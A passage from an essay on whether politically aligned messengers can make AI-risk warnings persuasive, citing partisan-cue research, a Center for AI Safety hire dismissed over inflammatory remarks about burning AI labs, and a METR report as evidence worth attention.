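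Barber and Pope's experiment on Trump's influence and Merkley and Stecula's account of climate news give this idea some support, but neither examined warnings about AI. The choice of messenger also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the proper reaction to the race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

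Evaluators and scored forecasts make belief depend less on the speaker, but people who listen to a friendly messenger still rely on someone they cannot check. Loyalty can make a false claim as persuasive as a true one, and for Republicans, Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax also comes from their own side. An ally is more useful for getting people to look at evidence they would otherwise have ignored, such as METR's report on Hugging Face, than as a substitute for that evidence.
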